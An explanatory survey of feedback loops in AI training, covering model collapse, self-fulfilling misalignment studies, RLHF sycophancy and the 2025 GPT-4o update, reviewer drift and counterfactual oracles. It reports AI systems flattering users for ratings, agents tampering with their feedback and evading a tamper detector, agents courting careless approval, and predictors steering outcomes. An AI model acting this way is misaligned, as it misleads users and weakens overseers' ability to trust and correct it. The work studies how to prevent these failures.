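The main experiment used three models with roughly 125M, 760M and 3B parameters. Each stream began with about 8,000 tokens from a real book. The model then wrote 105 chunks of 1,024 tokens and updated its weights after each one. At 15 points, the researchers paused the stream and measured how well the model predicted later passages from the same book. After each test, they restored the model to its state before the test so that the real passages could not affect the rest of the stream.

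The comparison group was trained on the same kind of generated text, but the changes from that training were discarded. Extra loss is how much higher a model's prediction error is than this group's, measured in nats. One extra nat means the model gives the correct next token a probability about 2.7 times lower on average.

| Condition | Who writes the training text? | Does the model keep the updates? | Extra loss, 125M | Extra loss, 760M |
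|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed loop | The model with its latest updates | Yes | 3.01 | 6.00 |
| Fixed generation | A frozen copy of the original model | Yes | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Comparison group | The model without these updates | No | 0 | 0 |

The closed loop increased the loss by 3.01 nats, which means the probability of the correct token was about 20 times lower. The 3B model's loss rose by 0.40 nats, so its probability was about 1.5 times lower.

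In fixed generation, the model still learned from synthetic text after every chunk, but its updates could not affect the text it learned from next. Cutting the arrow from the updated weights to later training text removed 98.3% of the damage in the 125M model and 98.8% in the 760M model. Larger weight changes do not explain the damage, because in a separate test fixed generation changed the weights more than the closed loop did, and learning from real text changed them even more while improving predictions.

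The third comparison, recorded replay, shows that deteriorated text harms a model both while the model can still read it and afterwards through the model's weights. By the end of the closed loop, about 99% of the four-token sequences were repetitions. The researchers gave a saved stream of this text to a 125M model that had adapted to different books. Reading the text without updating the weights added 1.61 nats of loss. Reading it and keeping the updates added 3.87 nats, of which the updates accounted for 2.27. In the 3B model, the updates added 0.19 nats.

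These figures are not shares of one total, because the text in fixed generation differs from the text in the closed loop. In late passages, the damage from keeping the updates averaged 0.75 nats, but the median was 0.006 nats. All the largest losses came from four of the 24 recorded streams.

Real text could interrupt the cycle. When the researchers replaced 33 of the 105 generated chunks with real ones at even intervals, only about 6% of the damage remained. When they grouped the same 33 chunks into bursts, about 60% remained. The damage nearly disappeared when they kept an update only if it did not worsen predictions on a separate real passage, but only 22 of 936 updates passed this test in the 125M model.

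This is strong evidence about feedback within a session, because each comparison changed a specific dependency and the models started from the same state. It is weaker evidence about the web, where new models usually start from scratch and learn from many sources. A developer could come closest to fixed generation by using one frozen model to write all its synthetic data. This would prevent errors from building up over successive versions, but the frozen model's own errors would remain.

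### When text about AI changes how AI behaves

Text can also affect later models through its subject. If models behave badly, people write news articles, research papers and stories about it, and later models learn from them what an AI is like:

model 1's behavior → text about AI → training set 2 → model 2's behavior

The feedback can run through text written entirely by people, so removing machine-written pages would not stop it. When descriptions of harmful AI make later models more harmful, researchers call the effect self-fulfilling misalignment. A model is misaligned if it acts against its developers' intentions, for example by deceiving them or avoiding shutdown.

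In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the arrow from text to behavior. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. One used ordinary data. Another used data filtered to remove most text about AI, which was about 9% of the documents in the main training stage. The other two used ordinary data plus about 1% artificial documents, in which AIs made bad choices for one model and good choices for the other.

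The models then answered 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering a choice between an aligned and a misaligned action. The artificial documents covered situations similar to those in the article-based questions, but not those in the textbook-based questions.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
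| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had a much larger effect than removing text about AI. This effect carried over to questions with no matching documents, but the harm from adding bad examples did not.

The researchers then trained all four models to follow instructions and prefer better answers, as developers do before release. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with good examples. But the model with bad examples now did better than the ordinary one, possibly because later training can correct bad behavior more easily if the model has already learned to recognize it. Adding good examples reduced average scores on seven tests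 of general ability by 2–4 percentage points.

Because the researchers chose the text themselves, the experiment is good evidence that text about AI can change a model's answers. However, the models only chose between two written options, which is much simpler than acting over a long task. The models were also far smaller than the leading ones, and the researchers trained only one of each kind, without some of the later training methods that leading developers use. The experiment does not measure the other arrow, from models' behavior to what people write about AI, so it does not show how strong the complete cycle is.

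Good examples also did not protect the models from emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model behave badly in general. More specific documents may work better. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which models learned to cheat to get high scores in training and then became generally misaligned. Documents that broke the association between such cheating and bad behavior eliminated the general misalignment.

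### Keeping human-written text available

Collections from before late 2022 contain almost no text from modern language models. A developer that trained only on such an archive would cut the path from current models to its own training set. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the leading developers already have these collections, while Shumailov and colleagues warn that newcomers may be at a disadvantage. But an archive contains nothing about later events, discoveries or changes in language. Used alongside newer text, it no longer cuts the path, but it can limit the damage as the original data did in the accumulation experiments. (Designers of AI predictors have proposed other ways to fix or label a dataset.)

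For newer text, a developer could filter out machine-written pages. Suppose 240 of 1,000 pages are machine-written, and a detector finds 90% of them while wrongly removing 1% of the human-written pages. The filtered set then contains 24 machine-written pages, or about 3%. If the detector finds only 15%, as Binoculars did in languages other than English, 204 machine-written pages remain, or about 21% of the set. Filtering can also remove unusual human writing, the kind most at risk from collapse. *SynthSentry* (2026), a paper on detecting synthetic text in training data, notes that earlier studies of collapse give developers no procedure for judging an unlabeled collection.

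With provenance records, which document where a text came from, developers would not have to guess from its style whether a model wrote it. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that companies share the information needed to identify their models' output. The records must be fairly accurate. Luo and colleagues tested a rule that learned only from text labeled as real. With correct labels, the rule did slightly better than checking each update against a real passage. It did worse on average when 21% of the labels were wrong, and clearly worse at 39%.

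A record of who typed a text is also not enough to rule out a model's influence. If someone reads a chatbot's answer and explains it in their own words, the text is human-written, but there is still a causal path from the model to the text. Even text that a developer pays people to write may not be independent of models, since Wu and colleagues cite evidence that some crowdworkers use models to write their answers.

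People also select what to publish. Someone who asks for ten drafts, discards the ones with mistakes and posts the best keeps many errors off the web. This may make real machine-written pages better training data than the unselected output in most collapse experiments. Selection cannot restore a rare fact that no draft contains, however, unless the person adds it. People may also prefer fluent or agreeable text to accurate text. (Training on users' ratings of a model's answers creates a similar problem.)

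A single developer can cut the path into its own training set by excluding new web text, but it cannot stop other models' text from reaching the web. Suppose 24 of 100 pages are machine-written and one developer's models wrote six of them. If that developer identified and removed all six, 18 of the remaining 94 pages, or 19%, would still be machine-written. To remove those, it would need reliable records from its competitors and from everyone who runs a freely available model on their own computer. Even if every developer cooperated, people could edit, translate or retype the text without keeping the record of its origin.

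## Assistants trained on their users' approval

Developers train AI assistants such as ChatGPT partly on people's ratings of their answers, hoping that the ratings will correct the model's mistakes. But an answer can change what a user believes and how the user feels, and both affect the rating. An assistant may therefore earn better ratings by agreeing with people than by telling them they are wrong. Researchers call the tendency to agree in this way sycophancy. In April 2025 it became so strong in an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

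### From an answer to the next assistant

The unrolled graph is:

answer 1 → user's beliefs and mood → rating 1 → reward model 1 → assistant 2 → answer 2 → …

The answer also has a direct arrow to the rating, because users can often recognize a correct or useful answer. Developers want to keep this arrow. The harmful path runs through the user's beliefs and mood.

The reward model is a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate answers or choose the better of two, and the developer fits the reward model to their choices. In the usual formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

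1 / (1 + e^(−(reward of A − reward of B))).

The predicted chance that a user prefers one answer to another is 50% if their rewards are equal and 62% if the first answer's reward is 0.5 higher. The developer then trains the assistant to give answers with higher rewards, while limiting how far it moves from its original behavior.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how this last step can turn a slight preference for agreement into a strong habit. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × reward), then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. β measures how strongly training favors high rewards. Suppose a user states a false belief, and the original assistant agrees with it 40% of the time. If raters choose the agreeing answer in 62% of comparisons, its reward is 0.5 higher than that of a correction. With β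 = 2, the trained assistant agrees 64% of the time, and with β = 4 it agrees 83% of the time. If raters had preferred the correction by the same margin, training with β = 2 would have reduced agreement to 20%.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favor answers that agree with a user's mistake. They added a user's false belief to questions from standard tests, generated 64 answers to each question that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers made the model agree more often on the questions where the reward favored agreement, and less often on the others. This is good evidence for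 the arrow from the reward model to the assistant's behavior, although companies' own reward models may differ from public ones.

There is also evidence that sycophantic answers influence the people who rate them. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarizes a 2026 study by Cheng and colleagues in *Science*. Sycophantic answers made people less willing to take responsibility and repair conflicts with others, but made them trust and prefer the assistant more.

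### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. They included better use of the assistant's memory of earlier conversations, newer data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

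A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and users' ratings score it 2 points below. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total and the ratings for 20%, the honest answer scores 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points higher. If the main signal counts for 60%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher.

The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's checks before the release did not prevent this. The model generally did well on the company's test questions, but none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. Some experts who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off, but they did not specifically report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI also gave the model to a small number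 of users, who seemed to like it, and decided to release the update because of their reactions. The company later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users measured ratings, preferences between answers and how much people used the model. In the causal graph, all three are effects of the user's beliefs and mood. A sycophantic model would therefore do well in the trial for the same reason it did well in training. The expert testers were better placed to notice the problem because they compared the model's behavior with OpenAI's written principles, which discourage sycophancy.

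The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

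| Change | Arrow it touched | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Rating → reward | Strengthened the arrow |
| Better use of memory | Earlier conversations → answer | Made sycophancy worse in some cases |
| New system prompt | Assistant → answer | Changed the answers without retraining |
| Return to the previous version | Reward → assistant in use | Cut the path for this update |
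| Sycophancy tests, and a rule that bad behavior can block a release | New assistant → its use | Put a gate on the arrow |
| Optional early trial for interested users | New assistant → its use | Added users' feedback to the decision at the gate |
| More weight on long-term satisfaction | Rating → reward | Would shift weight from immediate ratings to later reactions |

None of these changes removes the arrow from users' beliefs and mood to their ratings. The new tests are probably the most useful, because they can detect sycophancy even when users like it.

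The episode shows that a release can fail in this way, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report a test that removed one change at a time. The episode also involved only one update, so it does not show whether sycophancy would have kept growing over several rounds of training.

### Reviewers who have learned from the model

A developer might try to get independent labels by asking reviewers to judge each case before seeing the model's answer. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested whether such judgments stay independent when people have already seen the model's answers to other cases. The experiments involved 1,401 people in total.

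In the first experiment, 50 people each saw 100 groups of 12 faces for half a second and decided whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition model on these 5,000 judgments. When tested on new groups, half of which were more sad, the model chose "more sad" 65% of the time.

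The model exaggerated the bias because the human judgments were inconsistent. If labels are random except that 53% of them are "sad", a model matches the most labels by always answering "sad". When Glickman and Sharot trained the model on such labels, it did that. When they trained it on accurate labels with the same small bias, the model's bias stayed at 3 percentage points.

Another 50 people then judged 300 groups of faces. For each group, they gave an initial answer, saw the model's answer and could change theirs. Before they saw any of the model's answers, they had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time. During the experiment, their initial answers became steadily more biased, with the share of "more sad" rising from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last.

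Other groups of 50 saw the answers of people instead of the model, or received false information about who had given the answers:

| Who gave the answers | Who participants thought gave them | "More sad", first block | "More sad", last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Model | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| Model | Person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People | Model | 49.0% | 54.6% |

Participants' judgments did not become significantly more biased when they saw answers that they knew came from people. The model's stronger bias and people's readiness to learn from a machine therefore both contributed to the effect.

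In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. A program that overestimated the percentage by about 25 points on average raised people's own average overestimate from 0.6 to 2.7 points. An accurate program reduced the average size of their errors from 15.0 to 13.5 points. People thought the accurate program had influenced them more, but both programs had equally strong effects.

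A third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When the researchers asked it for pictures of financial managers, 85% of the results showed white men. After looking at such pictures, people chose a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager in 38% of trials, up from 32%. There was no such increase among people who had looked at abstract patterns.

These results are strong evidence for a path from a model's earlier answers, through what a reviewer has learned, to the reviewer's later labels. Hiding the current answer does not cut this path, so the labels are not blind. The influence is not always harmful, since people also learned from the accurate program. The experiments did not test how long the changes lasted, or complete the cycle by training a new model on the changed judgments. The face and dot tasks were quick and difficult, and people may learn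 less from a model when they have time to check the facts.

A developer could check for this kind of drift by regularly giving reviewers cases with known answers. If half the groups of faces are sad but a reviewer calls 61% of all the groups sad, the developer should correct that reviewer's labels before using them.

### Reviewers who stop checking

Some assistants work as agents, carrying out tasks in many steps and asking the user to approve certain actions. A user who approves an action is reviewing a decision and may also be supplying a training label. Wilson, Swana and colleagues point out in *Humanwashing* (2026) that loops in which a model learns from human feedback are not designed to provide oversight. An approval may be useful as a training label but not as oversight, or the reverse.

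Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that poor reviews can also make later reviews worse:

agent 1 → plans and summaries 1 → reviewer's attention → approval 1 → agent 2 → plans and summaries 2 → …

An agent produces more material than its reviewer can read carefully, so the reviewer starts to skim and approves plans that sound convincing. If the developer treats these approvals as signs of success, training favors confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve. Such summaries and plans make it even harder for the next reviewer to notice a problem.

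Suppose 20 of an agent's 100 plans contain a serious error. An attentive reviewer catches 16 of the errors and approves 84 plans, of which four are bad. A tired reviewer catches only five and approves 95 plans, of which 15 are bad. The approval rate has risen from 84% to 95%, so the agent seems to have improved, although its plans are the same.

Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence for the first part of this cycle. Users who repeatedly have to approve an agent's actions report that they stop paying close attention. Experienced programmers tend to assume that an agent will do what its plan describes, and that code is correct if it passes automated tests. Other studies found that people who rely on automation lose some of the skills they need to check it. Some of this evidence is preliminary or self-reported.

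The second part, that training on careless approvals produces agents that encourage carelessness, is a conjecture. Mitchell and colleagues call the cycle potential, and they do not report an experiment that trained an agent on tired reviewers' approvals. Sycophancy makes the conjecture plausible, because there training does seem to favor what raters like over what is correct. But an agent would gain less from an easy approval if its developer also tested whether its work succeeded.

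Studies of joint decisions also suggest that adding a person does not reliably catch a model's errors. Wilson and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than 100 studies, in which people working with AI performed worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone. Working together reduced performance in decision tasks and improved it in creative ones. Where the AI was better than people, the pair did worse than the AI alone, perhaps because people could not tell which of its answers to override. The review covers final performance, not the share of the AI's errors that people caught. Glickman and Sharot measured something closer to this. People switched to the biased model's answer 33% of the time when it disagreed with them about the faces, compared with 11% when another person disagreed.

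Planting known errors in the agent's work, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, is a direct way to measure a reviewer's attention. If the tired reviewer in the example catches five of 20 planted errors, the catch rate is about 25%. The reviewer also caught five real errors, which suggests that there were about 5/0.25 = 20 in total. This estimate assumes that the planted errors are as hard to notice as the real ones, and it is rough because there are so few errors.

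Mitchell and colleagues also suggest regular breaks, work without AI to maintain skills, and reviewers who do not benefit from approving the output. For important actions, the reviewer could write down a decision before seeing the agent's recommendation. These measures take time, and people may dislike systems that make them think harder. Monitoring reviewers is also workplace surveillance, and an employer could misuse the data to judge their performance.

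### Decoupled feedback

Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, draw causal graphs of a system that learns from a person's feedback. The designer intends the system's action to earn good feedback only by improving the state of the world, which the person observes. But the action can also directly affect the person, what the person observes, or the feedback data. In one of their examples, an AI that runs a city uses a web form to learn what residents want, then discovers that it can fill in the form itself. A sycophantic assistant gets good feedback mainly through the arrow from the action to the person.

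Everitt and Hutter's remedy is decoupled data, which are about situations other than the system's current one. For example, a person might compare two past conversations or describe what an assistant should do in an imagined one. Flattering a user may improve that user's rating, but it cannot change what someone else wrote last month about a similar conversation, so the developer can compare the two and notice the conflict. Everitt and Hutter cite a proof that, with sufficiently rich decoupled data, a system can learn people's true preferences even if some of the data are corrupt.

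In the strictest form of decoupled feedback, people whom the assistant has not influenced judge cases that it neither chose nor influenced. The graph then has no path from the assistant's answers to the judgments. Weaker forms leave some paths open. Everitt and Hutter warn that a system that plans far ahead might still corrupt the data systematically, accepting low rewards at first to get higher ones later.

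*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes learning processes that a system has no reason to manipulate. In one method, the system estimates what feedback people would have given if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, then pursues the goals implied by that feedback. This requires a good causal model of how people give feedback. The system may also ignore a genuine correction if people would not have made it under the harmless policy.

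*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents a simpler version. At each step, the system randomly chooses one action to carry out and independently chooses another to ask a person about. It learns only from the person's approval of the second action.

Suppose an honest answer deserves a rating of 1 and a flattering one deserves 0, but receiving flattery puts users in a good mood that adds 2 points to any rating they give. The assistant currently flatters users half of the time:

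| | Rating of honest answer | Rating of flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Users rate the answer they received | 1 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| Users rate a separately chosen answer | 1 + 1 = 2 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

In the second row, half of the users are in a good mood whichever answer they rate, so the average rating of each answer rises by 1 point. The good mood still raises the ratings but no longer gives flattering answers an advantage.

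Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The distance between two blocks represented the feedback, so an agent could change its own score by moving them. An agent trained in the standard way on its recorded rewards moved the blocks in 78% of episodes. One that learned from immediate approval of its own actions did so in 18%, and decoupling reduced this to 6%. An agent whose feedback could not be altered also moved the blocks in 6% of episodes, probably by accident. With a second learning method, decoupling reduced the rate from 26% to 12%. Using a detector to penalize tampering failed because the agent learned to move the blocks in ways the detector missed.

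The approval in these experiments came from a computer program that could identify the best actions. The method also assumes that tampering changes every rating by the same amount, and sycophancy can violate this assumption. Suppose the flattering answer convinces users of a false belief, and they then add 3 points only to answers that agree with it. If half of the users have received such an answer, the average rating of an agreeing answer rises from 0 to 1.5, while a correction still averages 1. Decoupling the answers is not enough here, and the developer also needs different raters.

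### Blind raters, outcome checks and delayed ratings

A developer can ask people who did not take part in a conversation to rate the assistant's answers. This cuts the path through the original user's beliefs and mood. Shapira and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that this would reduce sycophancy, because users who both write a prompt and rate the answer may reward agreement with their own mistakes. They also note that outside raters may prefer a supportive answer even if they do not share the user's belief.

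Separating the roles of prompt writer and rater also removes a source of bias. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, draw a graph in which a user's background affects both the prompt and the rating. For example, medical experts ask more specialized questions and are more likely to prefer detailed, technical answers. The ratings for technical answers then come disproportionately from people who like them. Assigning prompts to raters at random removes the arrow from the rater's background to the prompt. Raters with different backgrounds will still disagree, so an assistant trained on their average preference may suit some groups badly.

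Outside raters cost more than clicks on a thumbs-up button, and they know less about what the user needs. They cannot easily tell, for instance, whether a travel plan suits the user's family. Their ratings are also not strictly blind labels, because they have to read the model's answer. To get a blind label, the developer could have an expert answer the question without seeing the model's answer, then compare the two. This works best for factual questions, provided the expert has not already learned mistakes from the model.

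Outcome checks replace opinions with results, such as whether a program runs correctly or a computer can verify a proof. Flattery cannot change these results, but an agent that learns to pass an incomplete set of tests may write code that fails in other situations. Many questions also have no quick check, and some outcomes are selective labels, meaning that whether anyone observes them depends on whether the user follows the advice. If an assistant recommends against starting a business and the user agrees, nobody learns how the business would have done.

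Delayed ratings, such as a question a week later about whether the advice helped, give the user time to calm down and see the consequences. They fit OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. However, they slow training, fewer users reply, and those who reply may differ from those who do not. A delay does not help if the user still holds a false belief that the assistant confirmed. Delayed ratings may even reward an assistant for making people dependent on it, or for changing what they want, as a recommender can.

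Another option is to adjust the reward by penalizing agreement. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. In the example where the reward for agreeing with a false belief is 0.5 too high, the penalty is 0.5, and the assistant still agrees 40% of the time, as it did before training. The developer needs to know which beliefs are false and to detect agreement reliably. If detection is unreliable, the assistant may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

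Because independent judgments are expensive, a developer could use them on a random sample of answers to check its cheaper ratings. Suppose users approve 90% of the answers in 10,000 conversations. Experts examine a random sample of 400 answers, 360 of which users approved, and find that 60 of the approved answers wrongly agreed with the user. This suggests that about 17% of approvals are misleading, with a standard error of 2 percentage points. Mitchell and colleagues argue that training on people's preferences can support oversight only if developers audit approvals against independent measures in this way.

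## AI predictors: hiding answers and fixing the dataset

Some researchers propose making advanced AI safer by building predictors, or oracles, which answer questions but take no other actions. People still act on the answers, so if developers score a predictor on what happens afterwards, it can score better by giving self-fulfilling answers. Two designs aim to remove this reward. A counterfactual oracle learns only from answers that nobody read. The Scientist AI, which the nonprofit laboratory LawZero is developing, learns from a fixed dataset that its own answers cannot change.

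### Answers that change what they predict

The graph for a predictor scored on later events is:

answer 1 → readers' actions → outcome → score → predictor 2 → answer 2 → …

LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* compares the problem to a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and also has to predict the result. The player can be accurate by forecasting a defeat and then losing on purpose. Similarly, an AI predictor can make its forecast accurate by influencing people whose actions decide the outcome.

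Suppose a predictor publishes an estimate q of the probability that a bank will fail. If q is below 0.5, most customers leave their money in the bank, and the bank fails with probability 0.1. Otherwise they rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails with probability 0.9. An answer is consistent if it is still correct after people have read it. Here both 0.1 and 0.9 are consistent, so accuracy alone does not determine which one the predictor should give.

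Other questions have no consistent answer. Suppose a predictor's answer is q, the probability that a road will jam. If q is below 0.5, drivers use the road and it jams with probability 0.9. Otherwise they avoid it, and it jams with probability 0.1. Any answer below 0.5 is too low, and any answer of 0.5 or more is too high.

The problem is much older than machine learning. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, recounts that Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Simon, proved in 1954 that correct public predictions can exist, answering claims that they could not. The proofs require the outcome to change continuously with the prediction. If the outcome's probability is plotted against the prediction q, a continuous curve from q = 0 to q = 1 must meet the line where the two are equal, and the prediction is correct at that point. The drivers' response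 jumps over the line at q = 0.5 without meeting it.

Scoring can favor one consistent answer over another. With a squared-error score, the expected error of a correct probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for both of the bank's consistent answers, 0.1 and 0.9. But if a rush of withdrawals made failure 99% certain, the answer 0.99 would have an expected error of only 0.0099, so the predictor would get a better score by causing the rush.

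Whether training finds this answer depends on the method. A method that tries many predictors and keeps the best scorer would favor 0.99. A method that only moves each answer toward the observed outcomes would settle at a consistent answer that depends on where it started, like the lender that starts with too high a risk score.

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues warn in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) that a predictor that maximizes its accuracy could steer the world toward outcomes that are easy to predict, which are not generally good. Caution among those who read the predictions may not prevent this. For example, if a trusted model forecasts that a share price will fall, each investor gains by selling, even if all of them would prefer the price to rise.

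A model trained only on old records has never affected its own training data, so it was never rewarded for self-fulfilling answers. But Hubinger and colleagues point out that such records also contain no cases that would teach the model to ignore its own influence. It is therefore uncertain how the model would answer questions about the future.

### Learning only from answers that nobody read

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose the counterfactual oracle. It works like this:

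1. The oracle produces an answer, and a random event occasionally hides that answer from everyone. They call this an erasure.
2. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads the answer.
3. If there is an erasure, an automated system waits for the outcome and scores the answer.

The reward is

reward = I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the outcome, o is the answer, and S is a proper scoring rule. Such a rule gives the best expected score for reporting the true average of F. One example is −(F − o)². If an event has a 30% chance of happening when nobody reads the answer, the expected squared error is 0.21 for an answer of 0.3 and 0.25 for an answer of 0.5. The oracle therefore does best by reporting the average outcome under erasure.

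The answer affects people only in ordinary episodes, and the outcome affects the reward only in erased episodes, so no episode contains the whole harmful path. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) draws the two kinds of episode as separate graphs. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) combines them into one graph with two copies of the world, in which the reward depends only on the copy where nobody reads the answer.

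The erased episodes are a holdout, and their outcomes are blind labels if the oracle cannot influence them in any other way. Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) describes the same idea in ordinary machine-learning terms. While people use the system, the developer keeps training it on a random sample of real questions whose labels it cannot influence.

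Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* applies this approach to systems that learn from human judgments. Developers usually collect labels, train a system and then deploy it, so the training data become outdated as conditions change. Christiano instead proposes that people label a random sample of current cases, chosen after the system has responded to them. If the system cannot predict which cases will be labeled, it cannot behave well only on those cases.

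### The cost of hidden answers

People get no answer to the questions in the holdout, and somebody may have to label them. Suppose a system screens 10,000 documents a day and experts label 1% of them. At five minutes each, those 100 labels take more than eight hours a day. If 2% of the documents are of a new type, the experts label only two of these a day and need 50 days to label 100. Another post, *Synthesizing training data*, notes that the overseer has to stay available as long as the system operates and must label cases often for the system to adapt quickly. It proposes a way to continue without the overseer but calls the scheme "not very good".

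The label for a forecast can be what actually happens, but somebody must make sure that the relevant event can happen. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, an AI predicts whether a medical treatment will work. If its answer is erased, doctors must still test the treatment, or there will be no outcome to score the answer against.

The answers can also be wrong once people read them. In an experiment by Armstrong and O'Rourke, a small neural network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. If people saw it, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 after a published prediction of 6. A published prediction of 10.5 would have been correct, because 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The network's error fell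 to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones.

Sometimes this error is harmless or even desirable. If the road jams 90% of the time without a forecast, the counterfactual oracle predicts 90%, drivers avoid the road, and it jams only 10% of the time. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) argues that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true. Heitzig objects that the oracle describes the wrong world, because it assumes nobody reads the answer when the person asking intends to read it.

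Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe an oracle that chooses from a short list of answers believed to be safe. People read its answer before the outcome determines its reward, so the feedback remains. The short list can prevent elaborate manipulative messages, but an oracle that can only name a company could still raise that company's share price by naming it. They recommend asking such an oracle only questions for which publishing an answer does not change which answer is best.

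### How influence can leak into the holdout

Hiding one oracle's answer does not hide another's. Suppose two oracles forecast traffic on the same road, and each operator independently hides 1% of its forecasts. When the first oracle's forecast is hidden, drivers still see the second oracle's 99% of the time. If the second oracle predicts a 90% chance of a jam, drivers avoid the road and it jams only 10% of the time. The first oracle learns from these cases to predict 10%. When it publishes that figure and drivers believe it, they use the road, and the road jams.

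Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore warn against asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. Separate companies would have to coordinate, for example by using the same random draw to hide all their forecasts at once. Even then, drivers might act on patterns they had learned from earlier forecasts, as clinicians can with a risk score.

The design also relies on the automated scoring system being secure. If the oracle could alter its own score, it could increase its reward without anyone reading the answer. Wei Dai lists other problems that random selection leaves open, including that training might produce a system that pursues something other than accuracy on the current question. For example, it might give a bad answer now to make later questions easier, as some learners did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

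*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes an oracle design that erases answers only in the world model the system uses for planning. People can therefore read every real answer, but the system has to estimate correctly what would happen if they did not.

Hubinger and colleagues examine a similar approach for language models, in which the developer asks the model to predict a world where nobody reads its answer. A powerful model might give this such a low probability that it predicts a strange cause, such as a hostile AI taking control. A public commitment to hide answers at random would make an unread answer less surprising. But other AI systems in the predicted world might still predict the hidden answer, and people might act on those predictions. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the model would probably have to predict a world without any powerful AI systems. Asking only about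 the past would also help, although the model's estimate of when it was built might be imprecise.

### The Scientist AI's fixed dataset

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out a design that takes the effect of an answer into account without rewarding the predictor for that effect. The predictor, Q, estimates the probability that a statement y is true given some information x. Its training target is

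Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

The training target is the Bayesian posterior, which is the prior P₀ (the probabilities assigned before seeing any data) updated on Dₙ, a dataset of n observations. The target does not depend on what happens after people read the predictor's answers, because the dataset stays fixed throughout the training run.

The dataset distinguishes facts from claims. It records direct measurements as facts, but records most text as something a particular person or organization said. The predictor must infer whether each claim is true. This is meant to keep it from simply imitating what people write, including text in which they deceive others or pursue their own goals.

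The predictor also has to answer questions about its own influence, such as

Q(bank fails | x, do(deployed answer = q)).

The predictor treats the deployed answer, the one people receive, as an intervention, so a published forecast of 0.9 can cause customers to withdraw their money but is not evidence that the bank was already in trouble.

Training can include such questions, so the predictor does not have to guess from ordinary records whether to consider its own influence. Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small, artificial situations in which a prediction affects its outcome and adding the results to the dataset. *The Scientist AI*, an earlier overview from LawZero (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), describes asking what would happen if the system gave each of several possible answers, whether or not it would give them. According to the overview, ensuring accurate replies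 to these questions is still an open problem.

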